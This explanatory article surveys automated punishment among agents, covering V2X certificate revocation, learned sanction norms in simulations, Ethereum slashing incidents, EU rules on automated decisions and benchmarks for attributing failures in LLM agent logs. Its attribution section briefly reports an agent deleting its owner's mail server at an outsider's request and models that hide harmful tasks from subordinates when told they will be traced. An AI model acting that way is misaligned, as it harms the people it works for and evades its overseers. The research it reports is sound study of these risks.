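# Automated punishment in multi-agent systems: oversight, explanation, appeal and fairness audits

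## What automated punishment between agents is

Automated punishment means imposing a cost for breaking a rule, where a machine decides the cost or applies it. Here the rule-breakers are agents: programs, vehicles or robots that choose their own actions in an environment they share with others. The cost, or penalty, may be a fine, a lost deposit, a lower reputation score, a restriction or exclusion. The enforcer, which imposes the penalty, can be another agent, a central program or an institution with people in it. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that deployed it and is responsible for it. Machines such as speed cameras have penalised people for decades, but systems in which AI agents punish one another are still rare, and most of the evidence about them comes from simulations.

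### One vehicle, from first report to exclusion

Cars with V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radios broadcast their position and speed so that nearby vehicles can brake or warn their drivers in time. A digital certificate shows that the sender is a genuine, enrolled device. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a design for the authorities that issue and withdraw these certificates. In its simple example of abuse, a vehicle broadcasts its position as three metres to the left of where it really is, so it appears to oncoming traffic to be driving in the wrong lane.

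Other vehicles *detect* the problem when the false messages set off their alerts. Each one stores the suspicious messages and sends them to a central misbehaviour authority as a peer report, an accusation by one agent against another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests detection on vehicles that repeat one fixed position, add a constant offset to their true position, or make up new random coordinates for every message. The three-metre car adds a constant offset, so its track still looks like a real car's, unlike a series of random coordinates.

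The authority must then *attribute* the messages to a device. To protect privacy, each vehicle switches between many short-lived certificates (twenty are valid in any week, in the design's example), so reports against five certificates may concern five cars or only one. Separate offices hold different parts of the record, and the authority has to ask them whether two certificates belong to the same device. As reports accumulate, an algorithm opens an investigation, and the authority must *decide* whether the device misbehaved. If it did, the authority *penalises* it by adding it to a revocation list, and other vehicles then ignore its messages.

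Someone should also *notify* the punished party. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) models this step. The authority writes a report giving the reason for the revocation and broadcasts a revocation message, and the offending vehicle disables its own credentials and sends back a confirmation. All of this passes between machines, and a message that the car's owner could read would have to be separate.

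The last step is to *review* the case if the finding was wrong, but the 2018 design offers no way to undo a revocation. The vehicle can come back only by enrolling again like a new device, whether its owner tampered with it, its positioning unit failed or the reporters made a mistake.

Any system of automated punishment between agents involves six steps, even if its designers never specified some of them: detect, attribute, decide, penalise, notify and review. Designers who leave out a step are assuming its result. Without a review step, for example, the enforcer's first finding is treated as if it could not be wrong.

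### Where the idea comes from

The oldest model for automated punishment between agents is punishment between people. In many group tasks, everyone gains if all contribute, but each person gains more by leaving the work to the others. Disapproval or small penalties from ordinary members can discourage this. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) draw on a large literature about such peer punishment, with examples ranging from smoking in public places to small communities managing a shared natural resource. They also warn, citing the same literature, that norms enforced this way can discriminate against whole classes of people or preserve an economic arrangement that serves nobody well.

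Computer scientists took up the idea in normative multi-agent systems, where a norm is an explicit statement of what an agent must, may or must not do. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish regimentation, which makes violating a norm impossible, from regulation, which leaves the agent free to break the norm but attaches a consequence. In their worked example, a program named Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If it misses the deadline and has no emergency on record, a rule creates a fine of 20, which a separate multiplier raises to 200. Another norm then obliges a second program, Bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, and a further rule removes Bob from the system if it fails. The duty to punish is therefore also a norm backed by a penalty. The process takes about five seconds and includes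 no step at which anyone could object.

Yan and colleagues also summarise a general process model for such systems. A detector identifies an action that a norm covers, an evaluator judges it and chooses the sanction, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction had any effect, and a legislator revises the norms. A controller would be useful in the vehicle case, where nobody checks whether exclusion makes the roads safer. The model has no component for hearing the punished agent's side.

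Vinitsky and colleagues, working at DeepMind, let agents learn norms instead of writing the norms themselves. The agents play two computer games and learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In one game, berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour makes up more of the field, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and every agent prefers eating to planting. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. One hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target from play for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

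All punishments are public. Whenever one agent has another in range, a shared record stores who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. (Not firing counts as approval.) From this record each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability, Ψ, that the group would disapprove. The agent then receives an extra reward, Ω, on top of its points in the game:

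$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

Here α and β are constants, zero or greater. The extra reward encourages each agent to punish what the group punishes, and the beam discourages agents from doing those things.

Groups with this design converged on one berry colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups without it, and they earned more even after the penalties for being hit. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain came from a change in how the agents used the beam, not from less firing. But the design amplifies whatever pattern happens to arise early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, and kept punishing deviations from blue. The agents also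 fired at each other to get at food, and the record does not separate those shots from shots that expressed disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norm" the classifiers learned may have been to hit anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

The main difficulty for someone deciding whether to switch on such a system is that a violation is whatever the group has tended to punish. An agent accused in the berry game has no written norm that it can show it kept, so it can only point to its accusers' habits. All of this comes from a simulation that makes it easy to tell who did what, because each agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned.

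### What is in service, in trial and in simulation

The clearest deployed example of automated punishment comes from virtual economies. On proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum, programs that validate transactions put down a deposit, and the software destroys part of it if one of them signs two conflicting messages. The system is rule-based and needs no learning or judgment about intent. Markets in which agents built on large language models fine or exclude each other are less established. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely build systems of connected agents on purpose.

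Road traffic systems are between pilot and full service. Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025), in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, interviewed road authorities and suppliers in Europe and concluded that working deployments of vehicle-certificate systems remain limited, though Austria and Germany are among the countries that have made notable progress. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a format for reporting misbehaviour, and ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies another for Europe. The rules for acting on a report are less settled. ETSI notes that the European certificate policy leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future release. In the United States, USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* describes a revocation list of devices that have crossed a misbehaviour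 threshold, but *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), by the industry association 5GAA, found no common certificate policy there or in Canada.

The evidence is thinnest for robot fleets. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) tells a fictional story about drones and ground robots from several countries after an earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late because it ran into an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey, and the robot replies that its norm allows one only when the map is at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor wants an explanation. The story involves no fines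 for robots, but it shows that the person who imposes a remedy can be the one at fault. It is a thought experiment and not evidence about real fleets.

### Accountability, interpretability, appeal and audit

Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Drawing on several disciplines, they identify a core relationship in which one party gives an account of its conduct, another questions and debates that account, and the questioner then passes judgment, with the power to impose a sanction or a remedy such as compensation. For automated punishment, this means that someone must explain the decision to punish to a body that can impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Publishing the enforcer's logs does not provide accountability by itself, because no one has to answer questions from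 the outsiders who read them.

An enforcer's decision procedure is interpretable if a person can follow how the evidence led to the penalty. Alice's three-second deadline is interpretable, whereas the neural classifier in the berry game outputs a probability without a reason. An explanation is narrower, an account of one decision for a particular reader, such as the owner of the excluded car. People can write fluent explanations for a procedure that nobody can interpret, and the reader then cannot check whether the text describes what the procedure did.

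An appeal is a review of a single case, requested by the punished party, that can cancel the penalty and repair its effects. In a fairness audit, someone other than the enforcer examines many cases to check whether errors and penalties fall unequally on different groups. A system can handle one well and the other badly. For example, it might hear every appeal carefully but still accuse older vehicles more often because their positioning units are less accurate.

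### Punishment and containment

Containment means stopping or slowing an agent to prevent harm, without any finding that it deserves a penalty. Cutting power to a robot arm that has strayed into a walkway is containment. Reid and colleagues call one class of these measures recovery controls, which detect a failure already under way and limit its consequences. It can be reasonable to contain an agent on suspicion, because someone may die during a delay and a mistaken stop is usually short. A penalty responds to what the agent has already done, and it can wait for better evidence.

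The vehicle case shows how easily a protective measure turns into a punishment. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* also counts faults and errors as misbehaviour, which it labels "unintentional". This is sound as far as it goes, because other cars should disregard a false position whether it comes from a fraudster or a broken sensor. Disregarding those messages temporarily involves no blame. But if the exclusion outlasts the fault and there is no ordinary way to reverse it, the owner loses exactly what a penalty would take away, without anyone having to show that the owner deserved it. A practical test for distinguishing protection from punishment is whether the measure ends when the danger does.

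### Two kinds of error

An enforcer can go wrong by punishing an agent that kept the rules or by letting one that broke them go free.

| | Enforcer punishes | Enforcer does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent broke the rule** | Correct punishment | Missed violation |
| **Agent kept the rule** | False punishment | Correctly left alone |

The true positive rate (upper row) is the share of rule-breaking agents that the enforcer punishes, and the false positive rate (lower row) is the share of rule-abiding agents that it punishes.

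An automated system can wrongly punish agents even when every agent is honest. *SAFE* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulated a motorway with only honest vehicles, so any punishment was a mistake. A car passes a hazard and truthfully reports it. The hazard clears, and a later car sees an empty road and marks the earlier message as wrong. Every 60 seconds, a central unit turns these marks into trust scores, which start at 0.5, and blacklists any vehicle whose score falls to 0.2 or below. The system then ignores that vehicle's warnings about every event. In the scenario with a single hazard, it blacklisted 20 honest vehicles. The number fell to 6 when cars kept recording messages as they drove past and sent one corrected report on leaving the area, but this required at least twice as many feedback entries. Each configuration was run only once, so the results show how false punishment can happen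 but are weak evidence of how often it would happen on a real road.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, or at least to delay justified punishment. In *IPEK* (2026), another trust scheme for vehicles, the authority revokes a vehicle only after its score has stayed low for several rounds in a row. This protects an honest car from a single burst of bad marks, but it also lets a dishonest one keep lying during those rounds. *CATS* (2025) measures a similar tradeoff in simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 vehicles on the road at a time. Its method let through 257 times fewer bad messages than an older scheme in the setting meant to catch them, but it wrongly rejected about three times as many good messages as the same scheme in its most lenient setting. These ratios are for messages, and a ratio that looks good for filtering messages can be poor for punishing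 vehicles, because a wrongly rejected message is gone in a second, while a wrongly excluded vehicle may stay excluded for months.

### Who bears the penalty

A penalty can change behaviour through the agent's own learning or through the party responsible for the agent. In the berry game, the agent learns to avoid whatever brought on the penalty. Most agents at work today do not learn from a fine this way. Reid and colleagues also point out that agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal or liability have no lasting target. An operator can, for example, shut down a barred program and start a copy under another name. They conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who is answerable for it. Any effect the penalty has then comes through that party.

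Punishing an agent usually harms a person or a company. If a marketplace expels a purchasing agent, the firm behind it loses supplies. If a city's cars start ignoring one vehicle's warnings, the people inside it are less safe, even though they may have had no part in writing the software that misreported its position. Due process therefore matters even when the accused is a machine. It means that the operator learns the accusation and the evidence for it, can answer before someone other than the accuser, and can have a wrong decision reversed. The owner of the car that misreported its position may know only that its antenna came loose last week, but none of the reporting vehicles could have recorded that.

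## Deciding which violations a machine may punish by itself

A machine should not always decide alone to exclude a car like the one with the loose antenna. Whoever sets up the system can determine in advance when the machine may act alone by asking four questions about each rule and its penalty.

1. Is the breach provable from the record? Anyone can verify a provable violation from the stored evidence alone, as with two conflicting messages that carry the same digital signature. A judged violation, such as deceptive advertising or reckless merging, takes interpretation.
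2. Is the rule precise? People who apply it to the same facts should reach the same result. "Stay out of zone 4 while its light is red" is precise, and "merge considerately" is not.
3. Can the enforcer reverse the penalty? It can restore a reputation score, but it can't bring back the orders that an agent missed during a month's suspension.
4. Does the penalty reach a person? Every fine costs somebody something in the end. What matters is whether an identifiable person loses something important, such as income, an account or the use of a car.

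The first two questions need separate answers. People can have the exact text of an advertisement and still disagree about whether it deceives anyone. A speed limit for warehouse robots is precise, but a badly calibrated sensor may have measured a robot's speed wrongly.

If the record shows only that something is wrong, not that a particular agent broke a rule, the machine may contain the agent but should not punish it. If the penalty would take something important from a person, a human should decide first, even when the proof is complete, because the person may have an explanation that isn't in any record.

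When the loss falls only on agents and firms, the machine may punish automatically if the breach is provable, the rule is precise and the penalty is reversible. If one condition fails, it may punish provisionally, with a reviewer able to cancel the penalty before the loss becomes final. If two or more fail, a human should decide first. Counting failed conditions is a rule of thumb, and a very large penalty can justify having a human decide first even when only one fails.

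| Case | Provable? | Precise rule? | Reversible? | Reaches a person? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: an empty driverless van signs bookings for two junctions at the same second and loses its priority for a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Punish automatically |
| Traffic: other cars accuse a private car of reckless merging, and its owner faces a ban from an automated lane | No | No | Partly | Yes | Let a human decide first |
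| Robotics: sensors place a warehouse robot in a closed zone, and it drops to the back of the charging queue | No | Yes | Yes | No | Punish provisionally, with review |
| Robotics: a robot arm swings into a walkway, and nobody knows which program sent the command | No | Yes | No penalty | No penalty | Contain, do not punish |
| Virtual economy: a validator signs two conflicting votes and loses part of its deposit | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely in a serious way | Punish provisionally, with review |
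| Virtual economy: buyers accuse a seller's agent of deceptive advertising, and it faces expulsion from the market | No | No | No | No | Let a human decide first |

Only the validator's case comes from a system in service. The other five are illustrations.

### How slashing works

Ethereum is stricter than the scheme in the table. It takes a validator's money at once, and nobody can review the decision. Validators are programs that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks belong in the shared record. Each signs its proposals and votes with a secret key and has a deposit, or stake, of at least 32 ETH (the network's currency). Taking part of this deposit, called "slashing", is meant to deter validators from supporting two competing versions of the record, which they could otherwise do without losing money.

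Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists three offences. A validator may not propose two different blocks for the same slot, a period of 12 seconds. It may not cast two different votes for the same target checkpoint, a block that marks a stage in the record. And it may not cast a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes. Each vote links an accepted checkpoint, the source s, to a later one, the target t. The first vote surrounds the second when

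$$s_1 < s_2 < t_2 < t_1$$

For example, a vote from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8 surrounds a vote from 5 to 6. The longer vote contradicts what the validator had accepted in the shorter one.

For each of the three offences, the proof is two messages signed with the same key. A program that watches the network finds the pair and passes it on, and the validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes it. Every other participant can check the signatures. The software then deducts a first penalty and schedules the offender for removal. According to *Part 2* of eth2book, Benjamin Edgington's online handbook, the rest of the deposit stays locked for about 36 days. During that time the validator keeps losing small amounts as if it were absent, and may face a further deduction that grows when many validators fail together. Detection, attribution, decision and penalty take no human effort, but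 the operator has to notice the loss for itself.

### Accountable safety

Cryptographers call the property behind this system accountable safety. "Safety" means that participants never accept two conflicting records as final. Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, list accountable safety among the requirements for Ethereum's finalised record. The property has two halves:

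- If safety fails, participants can identify at least a certain number, f, of the validators that broke the protocol.
- Participants never identify an honest validator as a violator, except with negligible probability.

An attacker who wants two conflicting final records on Ethereum must expose at least a third of all the stake to slashing. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators holding two thirds of the stake have voted for it. Suppose there are 300 validators with equal stakes, and two conflicting blocks both become final. At least 200 validators voted for each block, so at least 200 + 200 − 300 = 100 validators voted for both. Their signed votes break the rule against double votes or, if the votes came from different rounds, the rule against surround votes.

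The second half depends on digital signatures. A validator that follows the protocol never signs two conflicting messages, and the chance of anyone forging its signature without the key is negligible. The false positive rate is therefore practically zero, as long as the software works and the key stays secret. Schemes that rely on peer reports can't achieve this, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut's motorway simulation showed.

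Identifying a violator is of limited use if there is nothing left to take from it. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) therefore defines a stricter property, slashable safety, which requires participants to identify violators before those violators withdraw their deposits. The paper also notes that a blockchain stalled by an attack may be unable to process the transaction that slashes the attacker.

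The proof also identifies only a key, and one party can own many keys. This matters for "restaking", in which one deposit backs several services. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) describes an attacker who owns 200 ETH and needs 100 ETH for an attack. Under a rule that takes an attacking identity's whole deposit, the attacker can split the money between two identities, attack with one and risk only half. The paper proves that no slashing rule in its model can prevent both this trick and a variant in which several of the attacker's identities take part in the attack.

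### Operators who break the rule by mistake

In the definition of accountable safety, an "honest" validator is one that follows the protocol. An operator who means well but runs the same key on two machines may sign conflicting messages, and the software then treats the validator as a violator. The validator did break the rule, so the punishment isn't false, but the proof can't distinguish the operator's mistake from an attack.

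Such mistakes account for nearly all slashing on Ethereum. As far as Edgington could determine, every case but one came from operators running the same keys on more than one machine, perhaps to keep a backup online. The exception was a deliberate attack on a relay (a service that passes blocks to proposers). Rated's *Slashings* counts 573 slashed keys in 151 events, in a network that Sarenche and colleagues put at more than a million validators. This record suggests that the people penalized were mostly careless, though it doesn't show how many attacks the threat of slashing has prevented.

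The largest incident of 2025, described in SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), followed this pattern. It involved validators using SSV's software, which divides the work of one validator among several operators. At 13:17 UTC on 10 September, SSV's staff detected the slashing of 39 validators belonging to the staking company Ankr. They contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected machines seven minutes later. At 15:44, more than two hours after the first penalty took effect, Ankr confirmed that the cause was a second copy of the validators, which someone had started outside SSV's system during maintenance.

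Ethereum had also slashed a single SSV validator earlier that day. SSV Network found only one signature in its logs and concluded that the conflicting one came from elsewhere, but it had not established where. The company has an interest in clearing its own software. Ankr's admission supports SSV Network's account of the 39 validators, but the company had no such confirmation for the single validator.

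The penalties were probably small. Ethereum's *Beacon Chain*, the official specification, now sets the first penalty at 1/4,096 of a validator's balance. That is about 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH, compared with about 1 ETH under the previous rules, according to Rated. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about 1,300 dollars, and estimated that the whole group might have lost more than 52,000 dollars. But a first penalty of 0.3 ETH would require a balance of about 1,230 ETH, which the rules do allow. Forty validators with 32 ETH each would lose about 0.31 ETH in total, so the figure reported for one validator may have been the first penalty for all of them.

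A smaller case followed on 13 March 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Lido Reports Slashing Incident but Losses Stay Under 1 ETH* (2026). Lido pools people's deposits and assigns them to operators. In Lido's *[Incident] Minor CSM Operator Slashing*, its contributors announced that one operator had lost less than 0.047 ETH, about 100 dollars, on six validators, which matches the 1/4,096 rule for six deposits of 32 ETH. The contributors expected the total loss to stay below 1 ETH and the operator's own bond to cover it. They did not yet know the cause, but the penalty did not depend on it.

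Ignoring intent is defensible because two conflicting signatures look the same whether they come from an attack or a mistake, so an exemption for mistakes would give every attacker an excuse. Operators can also prevent such mistakes by keeping each key on one machine. Edgington nevertheless argued for abolishing the first penalty, which he called unduly harsh because in practice it punished small operators for misconfigured machines. He was writing about a penalty of up to 1 ETH, and his objection is much weaker at 0.0078 ETH, at least for isolated mistakes.

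Polkadot limits the harm by delaying punishment. According to its *Offenses and Slashes* page, a slash takes effect only after 27 days, during which a governance proposal can reverse it. The page lists three small cases from Polkadot and its sister network, Kusama. One operator copied its keys while moving to a new server and never asked for relief. Another left a test machine running with copied keys and asked for a cancellation, which the network's council refused. A third saw a series of errors before its software crashed. It recorded what happened and opened a public technical discussion, and the council cancelled the slash because it believed the operator was not at fault. Three cases are weak evidence of how well the council judges in general, but they show that a reviewer can take account of a cause that isn't visible in the signatures.

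The documentation of Cosmos, another network, describes a cap on fines meant for faults without malice. If a badly configured signing device signs contradictory messages about many old blocks, the network fines the validator only for the first contradiction. It still "tombstones" the validator, which means barring it permanently.

Cosmos was more cautious when its validators began to serve newer blockchains. Two validators double-signed on one of these chains, Neutron, apparently without malice. Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing* reported that slashing there was not yet automatic, because people feared that faulty new software might punish validators that had done nothing wrong. The community therefore had to decide whether to slash the two validators, and some members argued that intent should not matter because "code is law". The caution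 was sound because a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. When an enforcer is new, people should make the decisions at first, even for provable violations.

### Breaches that no proof can settle

Slashing works because the offender leaves behind two signed messages, but a validator that stays silent leaves no such evidence. When a blockchain stops making progress, some validators may be refusing to vote, or the network may be failing to deliver their votes. Ethereum responds with an "inactivity leak", which gradually drains the deposits of validators that appear to be absent.

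*Babylon* (2022) describes how penalties for inactivity can punish honest validators. A group of dishonest validators builds a second chain in secret. The honest validators don't know about it and cast no votes there, so on that chain they appear inactive and lose their stake. On the public chain, the dishonest validators don't vote and lose theirs. Someone who later sees both chains can't tell which is the real one, or which of the punished validators were at fault. *Babylon* concludes that, without additional trust assumptions, nobody can prove that any validator is responsible for a stalled chain.

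Some manipulation also leaves no provable violation to punish. Sarenche and colleagues use game theory to analyse an attack by a validator that is due to propose the next block. The validator tells the current voters to support the previous block instead of the new one, and commits to leaving out any vote that disobeys. A voter whose vote is left out loses a quarter of its usual reward, so self-interested voters comply, and the attacker can then replace the new block and collect the profits from it. Sarenche and colleagues estimate the gain at about 170 euros per block, but they do not document attacks on the live network. Nobody signs conflicting messages, and when the attack succeeds the attacker has not broken the protocol. Their remedy is to let a committee, instead of a single proposer, determine which votes arrived in time. The attacker can then no longer threaten to leave votes out,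 so nobody has to work out who deserves a penalty.

One example of containment is the wallet company MetaMask's response to a suspected theft. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reported that block rewards from 18 of the company's validators, worth less than 1,000 dollars in total, had gone to an unknown address. As a precaution, MetaMask began withdrawing all 17,000 affected validators without any finding about who was responsible. So many withdrawals at once lengthened the queue for everyone leaving the network from three and a half days to almost two weeks.

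Another measure of this kind had no clear end. *Community Staking Module Committee*, a Lido discussion thread, describes how a committee locked one operator's bond for eight weeks after an incident involving an unknown actor. When the operator later asked what would happen next, the committee could not advise on further steps and extended the lock. The committee may have had good reasons, but it withheld the operator's money for longer even though nobody had found the operator guilty.

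### When the penalty reaches a person

The fourth question is also a legal one. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore sometimes permits a machine to punish someone before a human reviews the decision, which the table would not allow for a serious penalty on a person.

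An enforcer can't escape Article 22 by splitting the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that calculates trust scores for identifiable drivers could be making an automated decision if a separate road authority relies heavily on those scores to exclude drivers.

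In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier for a marketplace to justify automatic penalties against individual sellers. Designers have to work with the existing text until an amendment takes effect.

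The EU Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for decisions about people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, including those who are self-employed. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm, even if the worker consents to automation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, but a platform's exact duties under the directive will depend on the national law of each country where it operates.

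The EU AI Act does not generally forbid automatic penalties. It attaches duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight to uses that it classes as high-risk. Several of these uses matter for automated punishment:

- decisions on promoting or dismissing workers, assigning tasks according to their behaviour, or monitoring and evaluating them;
- assessing people's creditworthiness;
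- safety components in the management of road traffic;
- certain uses by the police and by authorities that grant public benefits.

The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act covers only systems that infer their outputs, so it probably excludes a simple fixed rule, such as the three-second deadline that the program Alice was fined for missing. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it could still apply if the same rule cut off a courier's income.

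In September 2026, California banned firing workers by AI alone, a position similar to that of the Platform Work Directive. For employers there, dismissal belongs in the "let a human decide first" row, however good the evidence is.

### When it reaches only firms and agents

These laws offer little when the loss falls on a company. The GDPR protects living people, so a limited company whose purchasing agent has been expelled from a market can't invoke Article 22, although a self-employed trader might. The Platform Work Directive protects people who work, not software agents. The AI Act doesn't list a market as high-risk merely because companies' agents fine each other automatically. None of these laws gives the agent any rights.

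The company must rely mainly on its contract and the market's rules. If those rules don't specify what counts as proof, who reviews a penalty and how the company gets its money back, the company may have to go to court over a fine smaller than the fee for a lawyer's letter. The market's designers therefore have to provide the protections that the law gives individuals.

An enforcer often can't distinguish a person from a company. Rated attributes 227 of the 573 slashed Ethereum keys to solo stakers, who run their own validators, and 243 to organisations with more than 5,000 keys each. The slashing software receives only a key in both cases. The designers of such a system should keep the automatic part of the penalty small enough for a person to tolerate, as Ethereum's first penalty now is, and let a human decide on anything larger.

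## Finding out which agent broke the rule

Attribution means establishing which agent, and which of its actions, caused a breach or a loss. In most shared systems the enforcer starts from a bad outcome, such as a collision or a lost order, and works backwards. This isn't necessary on Ethereum when a validator sends two conflicting messages, because both carry the validator's signature.

### Why a bad outcome seldom has one culprit

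Agents often act on someone else's instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The person who asked is an obvious candidate for blame, and the paper also considers the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine and the company whose training left the model open to such pressure. Penalizing only the agent would not affect any of them.

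Delegation can also make rule-breaking more likely. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested language models that pass tasks to a subordinate agent. A DeepSeek model delegated harmful tasks in 65% of cases, but in only 6% when its instructions warned that every act of the subordinate would be traced back to it. Some other models responded to the warning by disguising the harmful task better, so that the subordinate was less likely to object. These are laboratory results, but they suggest that always blaming the delegator would make some agents behave better and lead others to hide the harm in what they delegate.

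A later agent may also have had the job of catching an earlier mistake. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to notice it two steps later. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) assign this failure to different agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assigns it to the research agent, who made the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. Either definition is reasonable for someone repairing the system. But if a fine depends on the answer, the enforcer has to choose a definition before any incident occurs, because it determines who pays.

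Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe other cases that don't fit the search for a single culprit. Two robots may each send a command that would have been enough to cause an injury. If either command had been absent, the other would still have caused the injury, so asking "would it have happened anyway?" clears both robots. A command may look dangerous in the log even though it never affected the machine. The cause may also be an omission, such as a supervising agent's failure to send a halt signal.

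A single agent can be the work of several parties. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that one company may supply the base model, another the further training and a third the data.

### How often language models find the right agent

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using a language model as a judge. The model is given the log of a failed run and has to identify the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

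Zhang and colleagues started this line of research with a benchmark called Who&When. It has 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which had tried to answer questions using web searches and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels until they discussed them. The judges read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half they thought contained the mistake. At best, they identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

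These scores are low partly because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not all the input it received. If a purchasing agent orders the wrong part, its output makes it seem at fault, but its input might show that a planning agent gave it the wrong part number. Chen and colleagues found that developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

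Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, adds the missing material to 220 failed runs from three systems. With full records, a judge that could search through them named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the metadata (the agents' configuration and the system's design), it scored about 54% and 17%. In both tests the judge knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, a situation closer to an enforcer's, it scored 59.1% and 26.1% with full records. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a correction would have helped, raised the step score by only about three points.

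Mistakes made early in a run were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The judge found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Bad plans tend to cause visible trouble only later, when a different agent is acting on them, so an enforcer that relied on such a judge would tend to fail to identify the planner as the source.

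Experts don't fully agree on which agent or step was at fault either. In the first round of annotation by Chen and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators settled uncertain cases by discussion, so some of the answers treated as correct were negotiated. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the differing views in its benchmark, because annotators can reasonably disagree when they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. Such cases are judged violations, even when the log is complete.

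Current models are better at naming the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several commercial models on Who&When logs. On the long transcripts, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%.

| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
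|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 220 | about 54% | about 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records, correct answer unknown | 220 | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, full records, correct answer known | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When, short transcripts, Claude Opus 5 | probably 63 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, long transcripts, Claude Opus 5 | probably 28 | 82% | 36% |

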